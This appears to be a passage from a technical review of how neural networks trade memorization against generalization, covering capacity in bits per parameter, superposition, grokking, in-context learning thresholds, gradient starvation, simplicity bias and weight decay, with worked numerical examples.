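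Storage capacity can also limit a model. A table that assigns one of 50 random answers to each of 2,500 inputs contains about 14,100 bits. If each parameter stores 3.6 bits, a network with 1,000 parameters can hold only about a quarter of the table, whatever its width and depth.

### How many bits a parameter stores

The figure of 3.6 bits comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained GPT-2-style networks on random sequences, which follow no rule, so a network can only predict them by memorizing them. Each sequence has 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones, and therefore contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained network assigns a sequence the probability p, a compression program can use the network to encode it in −log₂ p bits. The amount memorized is the saving:

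M = Σ (704 + log₂ p)

The sum is over the training sequences. A sequence contributes 704 bits if the network predicts it with certainty and none if the network predicts it no better than chance.

The networks memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, M rose to a ceiling roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A network with 6.86 million parameters reached 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Networks of different shapes stored between 2.9 and 3.9 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not add storage.

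These values are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to use the parameters. On the largest dataset, one network had stored little more than half its usual amount when training ended, and Morris and colleagues expect that more training would have raised the total.

With real text, a network can also save bits by learning general patterns. To separate this from memorization, the researchers compared each network with a reference network trained on much more text. They counted only the bits saved beyond the reference as "unintended memorization". As they added training text, this quantity rose and then fell. The loss on new text got worse as the dataset approached the network's capacity and dropped quickly once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern called double descent. The turning point came at around 100,000 sequences, depending on the number of parameters. Networks trained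 on the largest datasets completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, so general patterns can explain those completions.

Morris and colleagues suggest that a network that has reached its capacity may have to share information between examples, and that this sharing produces generalization. Their experiments don't show that exceeding capacity causes generalization, because larger datasets are also more diverse, but the dependence on network size does suggest that capacity plays a role.

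Even if the theory is right, large models could still under-generalize. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of such a model trained on about 7 terabytes of text. The model has to compress that text heavily, but it can do so by learning the most common patterns while still storing many rarer facts separately.

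### A storage estimate for a small network

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) used the same approach on two-layer transformers that learn division modulo a prime number p. Here, a/b is the number c for which b·c leaves the remainder a when divided by p. With p = 7, for example, 3/2 is 5, because 2·5 = 10 leaves the remainder 3.

With p = 107, there are 107 × 106 = 11,342 questions, and the training set contains half of them, 5,671. Song and Ye count 109 possible answers because the vocabulary also includes a division sign and an equals sign. Each answer therefore takes log₂ 109, or about 6.77 bits, and all the training answers together take about 38,400 bits. Song and Ye measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter, so a network needs about 48,900 parameters to memorize the answers. Their networks have 32d² + (2p + 9)d parameters, where d is the width, so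 a network with 48,900 parameters has a width of about 36. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a width of about 15 would be enough.

The two capacity figures come from very different setups. Morris and colleagues count every token of a sequence, while Song and Ye count only the answer, although their network must also use parameters to tell the random inputs apart. Song and Ye also trained with strong weight decay and with dropout, which disables random parts of the network at each step. Both make memorizing harder. Their capacity measurements used much smaller networks, with about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown. Because the two figures differ by more than a factor of four, a storage estimate is only useful for a setup close to the one its figure came from.

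For several primes, the smallest networks that answered both training and new questions almost perfectly had slightly fewer parameters than the estimated number needed to memorize the training answers. This suggests that the networks learned something more compact than a list of answers, though a small error in that estimate could also explain the gap.

### More features than dimensions

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The cost is interference, meaning that one feature changes the reading of another. For example, a layer with two dimensions can represent five features, A to E, as five directions spaced 72° apart around a circle. The network reads the strength of a feature as

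r = max(0, Σ 1.447·cos θ − 0.447)

where the sum runs over all features present in the input, and θ is the angle between each of them and the feature to be read. The constants make the reading exact when a single feature is present at strength 1.

| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

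When A and C occur together, the network misses both and detects B, which is absent. If the training data never combined A and C, this error would not have affected the training loss. The network would fit its training data but fail on the new combination, an under-generalization caused by too few dimensions. When features are rare, this kind of error adds little to the training loss even if the combination does occur. If each feature independently appears in one input out of 1,000, only about 0.4% of the inputs with A contain any of the other four features.

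Researchers at Anthropic found in earlier work that small networks trained on unlimited data arrange features in pentagons. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues examined what happens when the data is limited. They trained a network to compress 10,000 features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. Each feature was present in one out of 1,000 inputs on average.

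With few training examples, the network spaced the examples evenly around a circle, while the features formed no clear pattern. It gave each example its own direction, which amounts to memorizing them. With many examples, it arranged five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. As the number of examples increased between these extremes, the error on new inputs rose and then fell.

At least in this toy network, the switch from memorizing examples to learning features seems to depend more on repeated evidence for a feature than on a lack of room for examples. Henighan and colleagues point out that, with unlimited numerical precision, the network could memorize any number of perpendicular training examples in just two dimensions. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose replication appears alongside the paper, tested both explanations. Changing the weight decay, which should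 limit how many examples fit, did not affect when the switch occurred. Across very different feature frequencies, the switch came when each feature had occurred about ten times in the training data, though the match was less clean in networks with more dimensions.

Jermyn also found that memorized examples can displace features. When one example occurred five times in a dataset of 30,000, the network used one direction to represent it and represented only four features instead of five.

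### Too small to combine facts

The clearest evidence that a network can be too small to learn a rule comes from tasks that require combining facts. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on two-hop questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" They trained on all the individual facts and 6,400 of the 8,000 possible questions, and replaced 5% or 10% of the training answers with random ones.

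A network with 4 layers and a width of 256 reached only 68% accuracy on new questions when 10% of the training answers were random. The smallest network tested that both learned the rule and memorized the random answers had 8 layers of the same width. Storage can't have been the obstacle for the four-layer network. The training answers and facts contain roughly 40,000 bits, and the network had about 3 million parameters in its layers, enough to store them more than fifty times over even at 0.785 bits per parameter.

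Depth is a more likely explanation, since the network has to find the mentor before it can look up the mentor's crush. Doubling the number of layers also doubled their parameters, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count. But Du and colleagues excluded all their four-layer networks as too weak, including one with a width of 512, whose layers have about twice as many parameters as those of the successful network. They report accuracy only for the narrower four-layer network. The depth explanation also fits Yao and colleagues' finding that each successive person in a chain of facts depends on a deeper layer.

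### The smallest network that reasons as well as any

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, tried to predict how large a network must be to infer new facts without writing out the steps. They trained networks on facts from a knowledge graph, in which named relations link pairs of entities. Some of the facts follow from others by rules that the training data never states. One rule is that a place is located in a region if a neighboring place is. The test consists of 1,000 facts that are missing from the training data but follow from it. For each one, the network must pick the right entity out of ten.

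For each graph, the researchers found the lowest test loss that any network reached at any point in training. The optimal size is the number of parameters of the smallest network that comes close to this loss. To predict it, they define the graph search entropy

H = N·(log₂ λ + h)

where N is the number of entities. The number λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, a table of which entities have links between them. It measures how many choices of next entity there are at a typical step of a random walk through the graph. The term h is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which relation the walk follows next.

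Suppose every entity has four outgoing and four incoming links. Then λ is 4, which adds 2 bits per entity. If each entity's four outgoing links have four different relations, h adds another 2 bits per entity. A graph with 1,000 such entities has a search entropy of 4,000 bits.

Across the artificial graphs, the optimal model size rose by about 124 parameters for each additional bit, and the linear fit explained 85% of the variation. Doubling the example to 2,000 entities should therefore add about half a million parameters. The fitted line also came close to the observed optimal size for FB15K-237, a collection of roughly 310,000 real facts about 14,505 entities.

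Wang and colleagues express the slope as 0.008 bits per parameter, about 450 times less than the storage figure from Morris and colleagues. They suggest that reasoning over facts is harder than memorizing them, but also note that search entropy measures something different from the information a network has to memorize. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much harder reasoning is.

In their experiments, the optimal model size increased with the numbers of entities, relations and training facts, but hardly changed with the number of rules. Most of the parameters may therefore represent the contents of the graph, with relatively few needed for the rules. The entities had random identifiers, so similarities between names could not reduce the number of parameters needed. Wang and colleagues expect that natural text would require no more parameters than their law predicts.

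They also prove that the optimal size grows in proportion to search entropy, but the proof assumes that the number of coefficients needed to describe each entity's answers grows at most linearly with the uncertainty of those answers. This nearly assumes the result's upper bound, so the measured relationship is better evidence than the proof.

### The argument from spare capacity

The opposite concern is that a network can be too large. A network with enough capacity can memorize every answer in its training data, and after that the training error no longer pushes it toward a rule. A smaller network has to learn the rule or leave some of the data unfitted. Spare capacity should therefore cause under-generalization.

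The weak point is the assumption that a network that can memorize will do so. For the prime 107, a network of width 62 has about 137,000 parameters, enough to memorize all the training answers 2.8 times over by Song and Ye's estimate. Yet at least one of ten such networks learned the rule without delay, reaching 98% accuracy on new questions no later than it reached 99% on the training questions.

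Song and Ye explain this by the speed of memorizing. They trained networks on random answers and found that the number of epochs needed was about

T = 12·e^(11.1·f)

where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the answers would fill. At f = 0.5, memorizing takes about 3,100 epochs. It takes about 190 at f = 0.25 and 37 at f = 0.1. A network with only a little spare capacity therefore memorizes so slowly that it can learn the rule first. In a much larger network, memorizing is faster than learning the rule, which leads to grokking.

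If this explanation is right, grokking should begin at the model size where learning the rule takes as long as memorizing random answers. Across ten primes, the predicted sizes were in almost the same order as the observed ones, but they were typically about 48% too high. The measured time for learning the rule may also include some memorizing, since both happen in the same run.

Even the largest networks eventually learned the rule. Of 17,360 training runs, 13,407 fitted the training questions before they succeeded on new ones, and only one fitted them but failed to reach 98% accuracy on new questions within the training budget. The widest networks, with 1,000 units, could store the training answers at p = 107 more than 600 times over, if the capacity estimate extrapolates to that width. In these experiments, spare capacity delayed learning of the rule but almost never prevented it. However,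 the conditions favored the rule because the training data contained half of all possible questions and weight decay was strong.

### Larger networks and longer training

The implicit-reasoning experiments show that comparing networks at one fixed training length can make larger ones appear to generalize better or worse than smaller ones. After brief training, the larger networks did much better than the small ones. After long training, test loss was lowest for networks of intermediate size and higher for larger ones, even though training loss kept falling with size. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks can match the best result if training stops at the right time but may overfit if it continues, so the higher test loss is weaker evidence for the spare-capacity argument than it appears.

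Song and Ye's larger networks also learned the rule in fewer epochs, with each doubling of the parameters roughly halving the number. Memorizing sped up even more, which is why the delay appeared. An epoch takes more computation in a larger network, so larger networks don't necessarily need less computation to reach the same accuracy. Henighan and colleagues did find combinations of network size and dataset size at which a larger toy network had a higher test loss, but the effect depended on weight decay and training length.

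Spare storage can also hold exceptions without harming the rule. In another experiment, Du and colleagues trained transformers on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, with 5% of the answers wrong. At first the models gave the right sums even for the corrupted examples. Later they memorized the wrong answers but remained nearly perfect on new sums. Using the logit lens, the researchers still found the right first digit one layer before the output for about half of the corrupted examples. The last layer then replaced it with the memorized digit.

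In the two-hop task, the researchers removed the information about the intermediate person from the network's activations. This also made the memorized wrong answers less likely, although a network that had stored an answer for each question would not use that information. So the network's exceptions depended on the computation it used for the rule. Du and colleagues kept the share of wrong answers at 10% or less, and expect generalization to collapse eventually as that share grows.

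The addition experiment also shows that storage capacity alone is a poor predictor of what a network will memorize. A network with 8 layers and a width of 128 failed to memorize all the wrong answers, which contained at most about 52,000 bits. It had about 1.6 million parameters, enough to store more than twenty times that amount even at the lower capacity figure.

Li and Webb's networks developed much like those in the modular-division experiments. With 50 symbols, the larger network formed a shared direction for the rule only long after its accuracy had leveled off, while the much smaller one showed no such delay. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, however, increasing model size did not slow the growth in the amount of data required. More parameters can provide the storage, dimensions or depth that a rule requires, but the variation that makes the rule easier to learn than the individual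 cases has to come from the data.

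## Competition between solutions during training

In Song and Ye's division networks, speed determined whether the networks memorized before learning the rule, but they almost always learned the rule eventually. In other settings, the solution a network learns first removes most of the training signal for the other, or the network learns the rule and later loses it. Both can happen even when the network can represent the rule and the data supports it.

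### Learning a task from the prompt

In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the input, without changing the model's parameters. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied it with transformers. Each task is a list w of eight numbers. The input contains up to 16 examples, each a random list x with the value y = w·x plus some noise, and the network predicts each y from the pairs before it. The training tasks come from a fixed set of M tasks, while the x values and the noise are new every time.

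Two solutions fit this training data. The memorizing solution assumes that the current task is one of the M training tasks, and it averages them according to how well each fits the examples so far:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ(y − wᵢ·x)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalizing solution is ridge regression, a standard formula that allows for any w:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

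The rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists their values, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose each task is a single number, the training tasks are 1 and −1, and σ² is 0.25. Given one example of the new task 3, with x = 1 and y = 3, the memorizing solution estimates 1 and ridge regression estimates 2.4. After four such examples, ridge regression estimates 2.82 and the memorizing solution still estimates 1. On the training tasks, however, no predictor can reach a lower loss than the memorizing solution.

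The transformer behaved like the memorizing solution with up to about 64 training tasks, and moved toward ridge regression with more. Raventós and colleagues then varied the amount of training for each number of tasks. Below a task-diversity threshold, which they found lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training made the predictions more like those of the memorizing solution. Above it, more training made them more like those of ridge regression, even though the memorizing solution would have had a lower training loss. Near the threshold, the network had trained on roughly 4,000 sequences per task, so the tasks were not rare.

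Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was only blurring the tasks it had stored. They replaced each task in the memorizing formula with a bell curve around it and chose the width that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better. The threshold also grew only about linearly with the number of dimensions, from roughly 16,000 tasks in 8 dimensions to 65,000 in 32, although the number of tasks needed to fill the space grows exponentially.

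### Two circuits that learn at different speeds

One explanation of the threshold is that limited capacity forces a network to find a rule once it can't store all the tasks. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) tested this explanation against one based on learning speed.

One experiment uses K random items, each with one of two labels. Each input lists 100 labeled items and then repeats one without its label, which the network has to predict. The network can store every item's label in its parameters, or find the matching item in the input and copy its label. Accuracy on new items measures copying, since the network can't have stored their labels. Accuracy on training items that have no match in the input measures storage.

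A small transformer memorized the labels when K was well below 10,000 and learned to copy when K was well above it. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, and intermediate solutions were rare.

To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy built a simpler model in which a multilayer perceptron stores labels and an attention layer copies them. The model adds the two outputs. The attention layer has only two adjustable numbers: β, which sets how sharply it singles out the matching item, and w, which sets how much the copied label counts. Early in training they change according to

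dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N)·w·e^β

where N is the number of labeled items in the input and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1. The important term is c₁, the average probability that the perceptron alone assigns to the wrong label. It starts at ½ and falls toward 0 as the perceptron memorizes, and copying slows down in proportion. Copying has almost no effect on memorizing at this stage, because its contribution to the loss is tiny until it suddenly takes off.

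Copying therefore has to take off before memorizing has used up the error. Nguyen and Reddy's condition is

N·√(2π)·e^(−β₀) < 2∫c₁ dt

where β₀ is the initial value of β and the integral runs over unlimited training. The left side is the time copying would take if the network couldn't memorize at all. The right side measures how long memorizing takes.

For example, suppose the left side is 1,000 steps and c₁ decays exponentially, so that the right side equals the decay time. With a decay time of 2,000 steps, copying appears after about 1,390 steps. With 1,100 it appears after about 2,640, and with 900 it never does. Late successes require a decay time just above 1,000, so they are rare. Because β₀ enters through an exponential, small differences between random seeds can put a network on either side of this threshold.

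In separate measurements, Nguyen and Reddy found that the perceptron could memorize the labels of every dataset they tried, up to 50,000 items, so its capacity did not set the threshold near 10,000. Memorization time grew as K^0.7. Combined with the condition above, this predicts a threshold proportional to N^1.43, and the measured exponent for the original transformer was 1.41. Doubling the input length therefore multiplies the threshold by about 2.7.

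Another of their tests makes the capacity explanation even less plausible. When every input had exactly 50 items with each label, the threshold rose greatly and many more networks failed to learn copying, even though the number of labels to store was the same. The change removed a slight imbalance between labels in the random inputs, which in their theory first pushes w in the right direction.

At least among the small networks in the regression experiments, larger ones needed more tasks before they generalized. Either capacity or memorization speed could explain this, because larger networks usually also memorize faster. Nguyen and Reddy don't rule out that capacity determines the number of tasks needed in other networks.

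### Slowing down only the generalizing circuit

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) changed the learning speed directly. A two-layer transformer predicts the next state in sequences from K Markov chains, each with ten states and a table of probabilities for moving between them. The transformer can look up which states followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain, or it can identify the chain and retrieve its stored table.

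The network memorized and never learned the general method when there were fewer than about 94 chains. Above that threshold, the general method appeared abruptly, at a time that didn't depend on the number of chains. The researchers then reduced the gradient for one part of the general circuit, the first layer's attention to the previous state, without changing the network's computation. This roughly doubled the threshold. The data, capacity and available solutions were the same, so only the speed of learning can explain the change. Speeding up memorization by feeding the chain's identity into a later layer raised the threshold tenfold, but it also gave the network extra information.

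Capacity does matter at a second threshold. Between 94 and about 7,000 chains, the network first generalized and later switched to memorizing, which is called transient generalization. The closer the number of chains was to 7,000, the longer the switch took, and Gibson and colleagues infer that the switch never happens above that number. In a reduced model of the memorizing circuit, the corresponding threshold fell by a factor of ten when they removed one hidden layer from the part that retrieves the tables. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation. A second estimate, based on the share of chains the network had memorized, was about 5,000.

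In the memorizing networks, the second attention layer also computed a vector for each sequence that identified its chain, and with 64 chains these vectors formed well-separated clusters. When the researchers copied a vector from one chain's sequence into a sequence from another chain, the network predicted according to the first chain's table. A network can therefore represent every training task as a distinct, usable concept and still fail on new tasks. The reduced model failed in this way even when the vector had room for all 100 transition probabilities, which would have let it handle any chain.

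### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the same competition without reference to circuits. They treat a network's prediction as a weighted average of the memorizing and the generalizing solution. The weight of the memorizing solution is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), with

η = γ·T^(1−α)·ΔL − log 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here T is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the generalizing solution's training loss minus the memorizing solution's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing solutions. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate them by compressing the code and data that each solution needs. They fit the constants α, β and γ to the networks' predictions (this β is unrelated to the attention strength above).

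Early in training the second term dominates and favors the simpler solution. Ridge regression is simple because it doesn't need a list of tasks. As T increases, the first term catches up, and the network moves to the solution with the lower loss. The two solutions have equal weight when

T = [log 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

More tasks make the list longer and usually reduce its advantage in loss, so the switch comes later. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time to the switch.

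Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, a version of the item-label task, and a task in which the network estimates the mix of colored balls in an urn. With its three constants fitted, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' regression predictions and did about as well on the other two tasks. Wider networks had a smaller fitted complexity penalty and memorized more.

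The formula accurately describes when networks change solutions, but it doesn't establish that they weigh the two solutions against each other. The power T^(1−α) comes from an assumption about how fast training reduces the loss, so the formula already includes learning speed. It can't explain why networks with the same data and size end up with different solutions near the threshold, or why Gibson and colleagues' change to a single gradient shifted that threshold.

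### Whether the generalizing solution lasts

According to Raventós and colleagues, a network trained above the task-diversity threshold only gets closer to ridge regression as training continues. To see whether this would eventually reverse, they trained smaller networks for up to 2 million steps. Most of those trained on fewer tasks than the threshold for that size, about 2,900, approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, while those above the threshold approached it throughout training.

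Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this claim. In their experiments, networks drifted slowly toward memorizing even at high task diversity. If so, a threshold measured with a fixed amount of training would be the task diversity above which the switch to memorizing takes longer than the experiment.

They show the drift on the urn task, so it doesn't directly contradict the regression measurements. By their formula, the switch also never happens if there are so many tasks that the two solutions make practically the same predictions. The slowest switches they observed came even later than predicted, which they attribute to the learning-rate schedule.

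Gibson and colleagues' second threshold is a possible compromise, since it makes the generalizing solution temporary at moderate diversity and permanent once memorizing exceeds the network's capacity. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar temporary period of generalization, which lasts longer with more diversity, in a solvable model of documents made from a limited set of topics. The evidence for permanence is weaker, because no training run is long enough to demonstrate it.

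Why memorizing returns is also unsettled. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, copying leaves so little error that memorizing slows dramatically, but memorizing doesn't stop. Once the perceptron has stored the labels, little error remains to sustain copying, and weight decay on w gradually removes it. Without that weight decay, copying persists. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) instead argues that the generalizing solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorizing one, and that a network passes through this simpler version on its way to fitting the training tasks. On that view, the network generalizes because it still underfits those tasks, and it has no separate generalizing circuit to lose.

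### How one feature starves another

Simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions, can also keep a network on a shallow pattern when there is nothing to memorize. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined each handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car and each handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to classify every training image. The networks relied entirely on the digits, and replacing the photographs had no effect on their answers. Larger networks, regularization and ensembles didn't change this.

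One mechanism that could produce this result is gradient starvation, which a model with two features is enough to demonstrate. Let the label y be 1 or −1. The easy feature is always 3y and the hard one is always y, so both identify the label perfectly, but the easy one is three times as strong. The model computes the score w₁·3y + w₂·y, and the margin m = 3w₁ + w₂ measures how strongly the score favors the right label. With the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

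dw₁/dt = 3/(1 + e^m)

dw₂/dt = 1/(1 + e^m)

The factor 1/(1 + e^m) is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. It scales the gradients for both features, so any progress on the easy feature also reduces the gradient for the hard one. The table compares training on both features with training on the hard feature alone, starting from zero weights.

| Training time | Gradient for w₂, hard feature alone | w₂, hard feature alone | Gradient for w₂, both features | w₂, both features |
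|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.18 | 0.010 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 4.57 | 0.0010 | 0.69 |

At time 100, the hard feature accounts for only a tenth of the margin. If the easy feature then points to the wrong label in a test case, the score is about −5.5 and the model is confidently wrong. If the easy feature is absent, the model can still use the hard feature, and it gives the right label a probability of 67%.

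The original definition of gradient starvation is slightly different. According to *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), the original work defines it by how the network's final response to one feature decreases as another gets stronger, and doesn't explicitly show gradients shrinking during training.

An easy feature completely starves a harder one only if it fits all the training examples. If a few examples contradict it, their loss stays high, and they contribute a growing share of the total gradient as the gradients from the other examples shrink. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that this can be enough for a capable model to overcome the simplicity bias.

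### Features that training leaves out

In a deep network, training has to build a feature before the readout can use it, so a small gradient can hinder learning more than in the example. *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* (Yang, Zhang and Bottou, 2025) proposes an "information saturation bottleneck", in which a network stops acquiring features once those it has carry enough information to reduce the training error.

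Part of their evidence comes from earlier experiments on joined images, in which the easy half was 99% correlated with the label. After training, researchers kept the representation fixed and retrained only the readout on balanced data, where the easy half did not predict the label. Accuracy was 81% for digits joined with CIFAR photographs, compared with 90% for a network trained directly on balanced data, and 94% for digits joined with pictures of clothing, compared with 97%. The networks had therefore learned most of what they needed about the harder half, but the representation lacked some of it, which a new readout could not recover.

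Yang, Zhang and Bottou divided a fixed amount of training on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, among several copies of a ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds. They then joined the copies' representations and trained a linear probe on each of four datasets, three of which weren't part of the original training.

| Networks | Steps per network | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
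|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450,000 | 78.4% | 33.7% | 71.0% | 90.4% |
| 2 | 200,000 | 78.5% | 40.4% | 74.2% | 91.2% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 78.3% | 42.9% | 76.8% | 92.7% |
| 5 | 80,000 | 77.8% | 46.2% | 77.1% | 92.8% |

On ImageNet the extra networks made no difference, but on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, five short-trained networks beat the long-trained one by 12.5 points. Each network seems to have learned a different selection of features that are interchangeable on ImageNet but not elsewhere. A single larger network does not provide the same benefit. In an earlier study that Yang, Zhang and Bottou cite, four joined networks reached 46.6% on iNaturalist, while one network with the same total number of parameters reached 37.3%.

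But joining five networks also gives the probe five times as many inputs, and shorter training alone might produce a representation better suited to other tasks. A single network trained for 80,000 steps would have tested the second possibility, but the experiment did not include one. The experiment also concerns features that are redundant with one another, whether or not some are simpler.

They also illustrate the bottleneck with a toy problem, in which a network that keeps only one of two features can solve just two of four subtasks. The example assumes that the network keeps only one feature, so it shows how such a bias would limit a network but can't be evidence that networks have it.

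### Blocking or a reasonable choice

If an easy feature explains the training data, ignoring a harder one may be the best use of that data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, develop this view with the principle of minimum description length. A learner should pick the rule p that minimizes

L(p) + N·D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. Suppose an easy rule takes 100 bits and costs 0.3 extra bits per example, while a harder rule takes 1,000 bits and predicts as well as possible. The easy rule is the better choice up to 3,000 examples.

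Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell whether a colored handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In one series of experiments, color was an easy but less reliable clue. In another, the images had small watermarks that were highly predictive, but using them required memorizing many patterns. The researchers varied the size of the training dataset and found the size at which the networks began to rely more on another feature. Across all settings, the observed and predicted sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

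With more data, networks in the first series switched from relying on color to relying on shape, and those in the second switched from shape to watermarks. The second switch resembles transient generalization, since in both cases a more complex solution that fits the training data better replaces a rule that carries over to new conditions.

These results explain much of simplicity bias without any blocking. When a digit and a photograph both identify the label perfectly, the rule based on the digit is simpler and therefore preferable at any N, so Shah and colleagues' main result doesn't distinguish between the two readings. They also found that networks choose the simple feature when it is less predictive, but Marty and colleagues expect this too if the dataset is small enough. The loss of 3 to 9 points after retraining the readout doesn't settle the matter either, because a learner that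 makes the best choice for the original data gains nothing by building a feature it doesn't need.

To distinguish blocking from preference, an experiment has to change only how fast the network learns one solution, keeping the data and the available solutions the same. Gibson and colleagues did this by slowing the learning of the general circuit, and the threshold doubled. If the outcome depended only on fit and rule length, the threshold would have stayed the same.

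The compression account could accommodate their result, but only by becoming partly circular. Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) from how much data a network needs to learn the rule, so anything that makes a rule harder to learn can also make it count as more complex. Their measure then partly reflects the competition between solutions that it is supposed to explain.

For simple and hard visual features, the evidence for blocking is less direct. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* notes that optimizers that don't use gradients also favor simple solutions, possibly because many more parameter settings implement them. Starvation can't explain the preference in those optimizers. An experiment like Gibson and colleagues' would test for blocking by slowing only the learning of the digit and checking whether the network then learns to use the photograph.

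## How weight decay and other regularization act

In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, which solution a network reached depended on how fast it learned each one. With weight decay, the result also depends on how large each solution's weights have to be, so training can keep changing the network after its training error reaches zero.

### The update and a two-solution example

With weight decay, each step of gradient descent changes a weight w according to

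w ← (1 − ηλ)·w − η·∂L/∂w

where L is the loss on the training data, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. This is the same as plain gradient descent on L plus a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared weights. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a weight with no gradient halves in about 6,900 steps. Most experiments below use AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the gradient for each weight but shrinks the weights in the same way.

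Suppose a network can raise its score for the right answer in two ways. Each unit of the weight u adds 2 to the score through the generalizing solution, and each unit of the weight v adds 1 through the memorizing solution. The target score in training is 10, and the loss is half the squared error.

| | u | v | Score | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing only | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Generalizing only | 5 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
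| Cheapest mixture | 4 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

All three fit the training data perfectly. On a new input, the generalizing solution adds 2u to the score of the right answer, and the memorizing solution adds v to the score of some wrong one. The mixture with the smallest weight penalty adds 8 to the right answer's score and 2 to the wrong one's, so it answers correctly.

Now suppose the network has already memorized the data, so u = 0 and v = 10. Without decay there is no gradient, and nothing changes. Weak decay lowers the score a little, and the gradient restores it mainly through u, which is twice as effective. After t steps the weights are approximately

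u = 4 − 4e^(−ηλt)

v = 2 + 8e^(−ηλt)

The generalizing solution overtakes the memorizing one after about 0.98/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.001, this takes about 10,000 steps for λ = 0.1 and about 100,000 for λ = 0.01. Training ends close to the same mixture in both cases. (From zero weights, gradient descent would go straight to that mixture, so the delay arises only if the network memorizes first.)

### Grokking and ordered representations

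Power and colleagues discovered grokking in small transformers trained on arithmetic operations such as addition modulo a prime p, where the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, studied a simpler model for ordinary addition to find out what changes inside a network during this late rise in test accuracy. Each number k has a trainable vector E_k, called its embedding. The model adds the embeddings of the two numbers and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that outputs the answer.

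Suppose the training data contains 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 1 + 3, 2 + 2 and 1 + 2. If the decoder fits the data and never gives two different inputs the same output, then E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁, because 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 have the same answer. The vector for 1 is therefore midway between those for 0 and 2. Similarly, the vector for 2 is midway between those for 1 and 3, so all four are evenly spaced. This means E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂, so the model answers 3 for the unseen 0 + 3, as it does for 1 + 2. This generalization goes beyond coverage, since no swap of interchangeable parts connects 0 + 3 to a training case, and it works because the model is designed to add its two vectors.

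In a fully ordered representation, the step from k to k + 1 is the same vector for every k, which gives an abstraction score of 1. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the equalities between sums of embeddings held in trained models. The accuracy they predicted from the embeddings alone closely matched the models' actual accuracy.

Their theory also explains why grokking requires a minimum amount of data. The numbers 0 to 9 form 55 pairs, counting i + j and j + i as one. When the training set contains about 40% of these pairs, the probability that its equalities permit only evenly spaced embeddings rises sharply. The number of training steps networks needed to form an ordered representation also changed sharply at that point. Above that point, more data made the order appear sooner, as the theory predicts, although the predicted times only roughly matched the observed ones.

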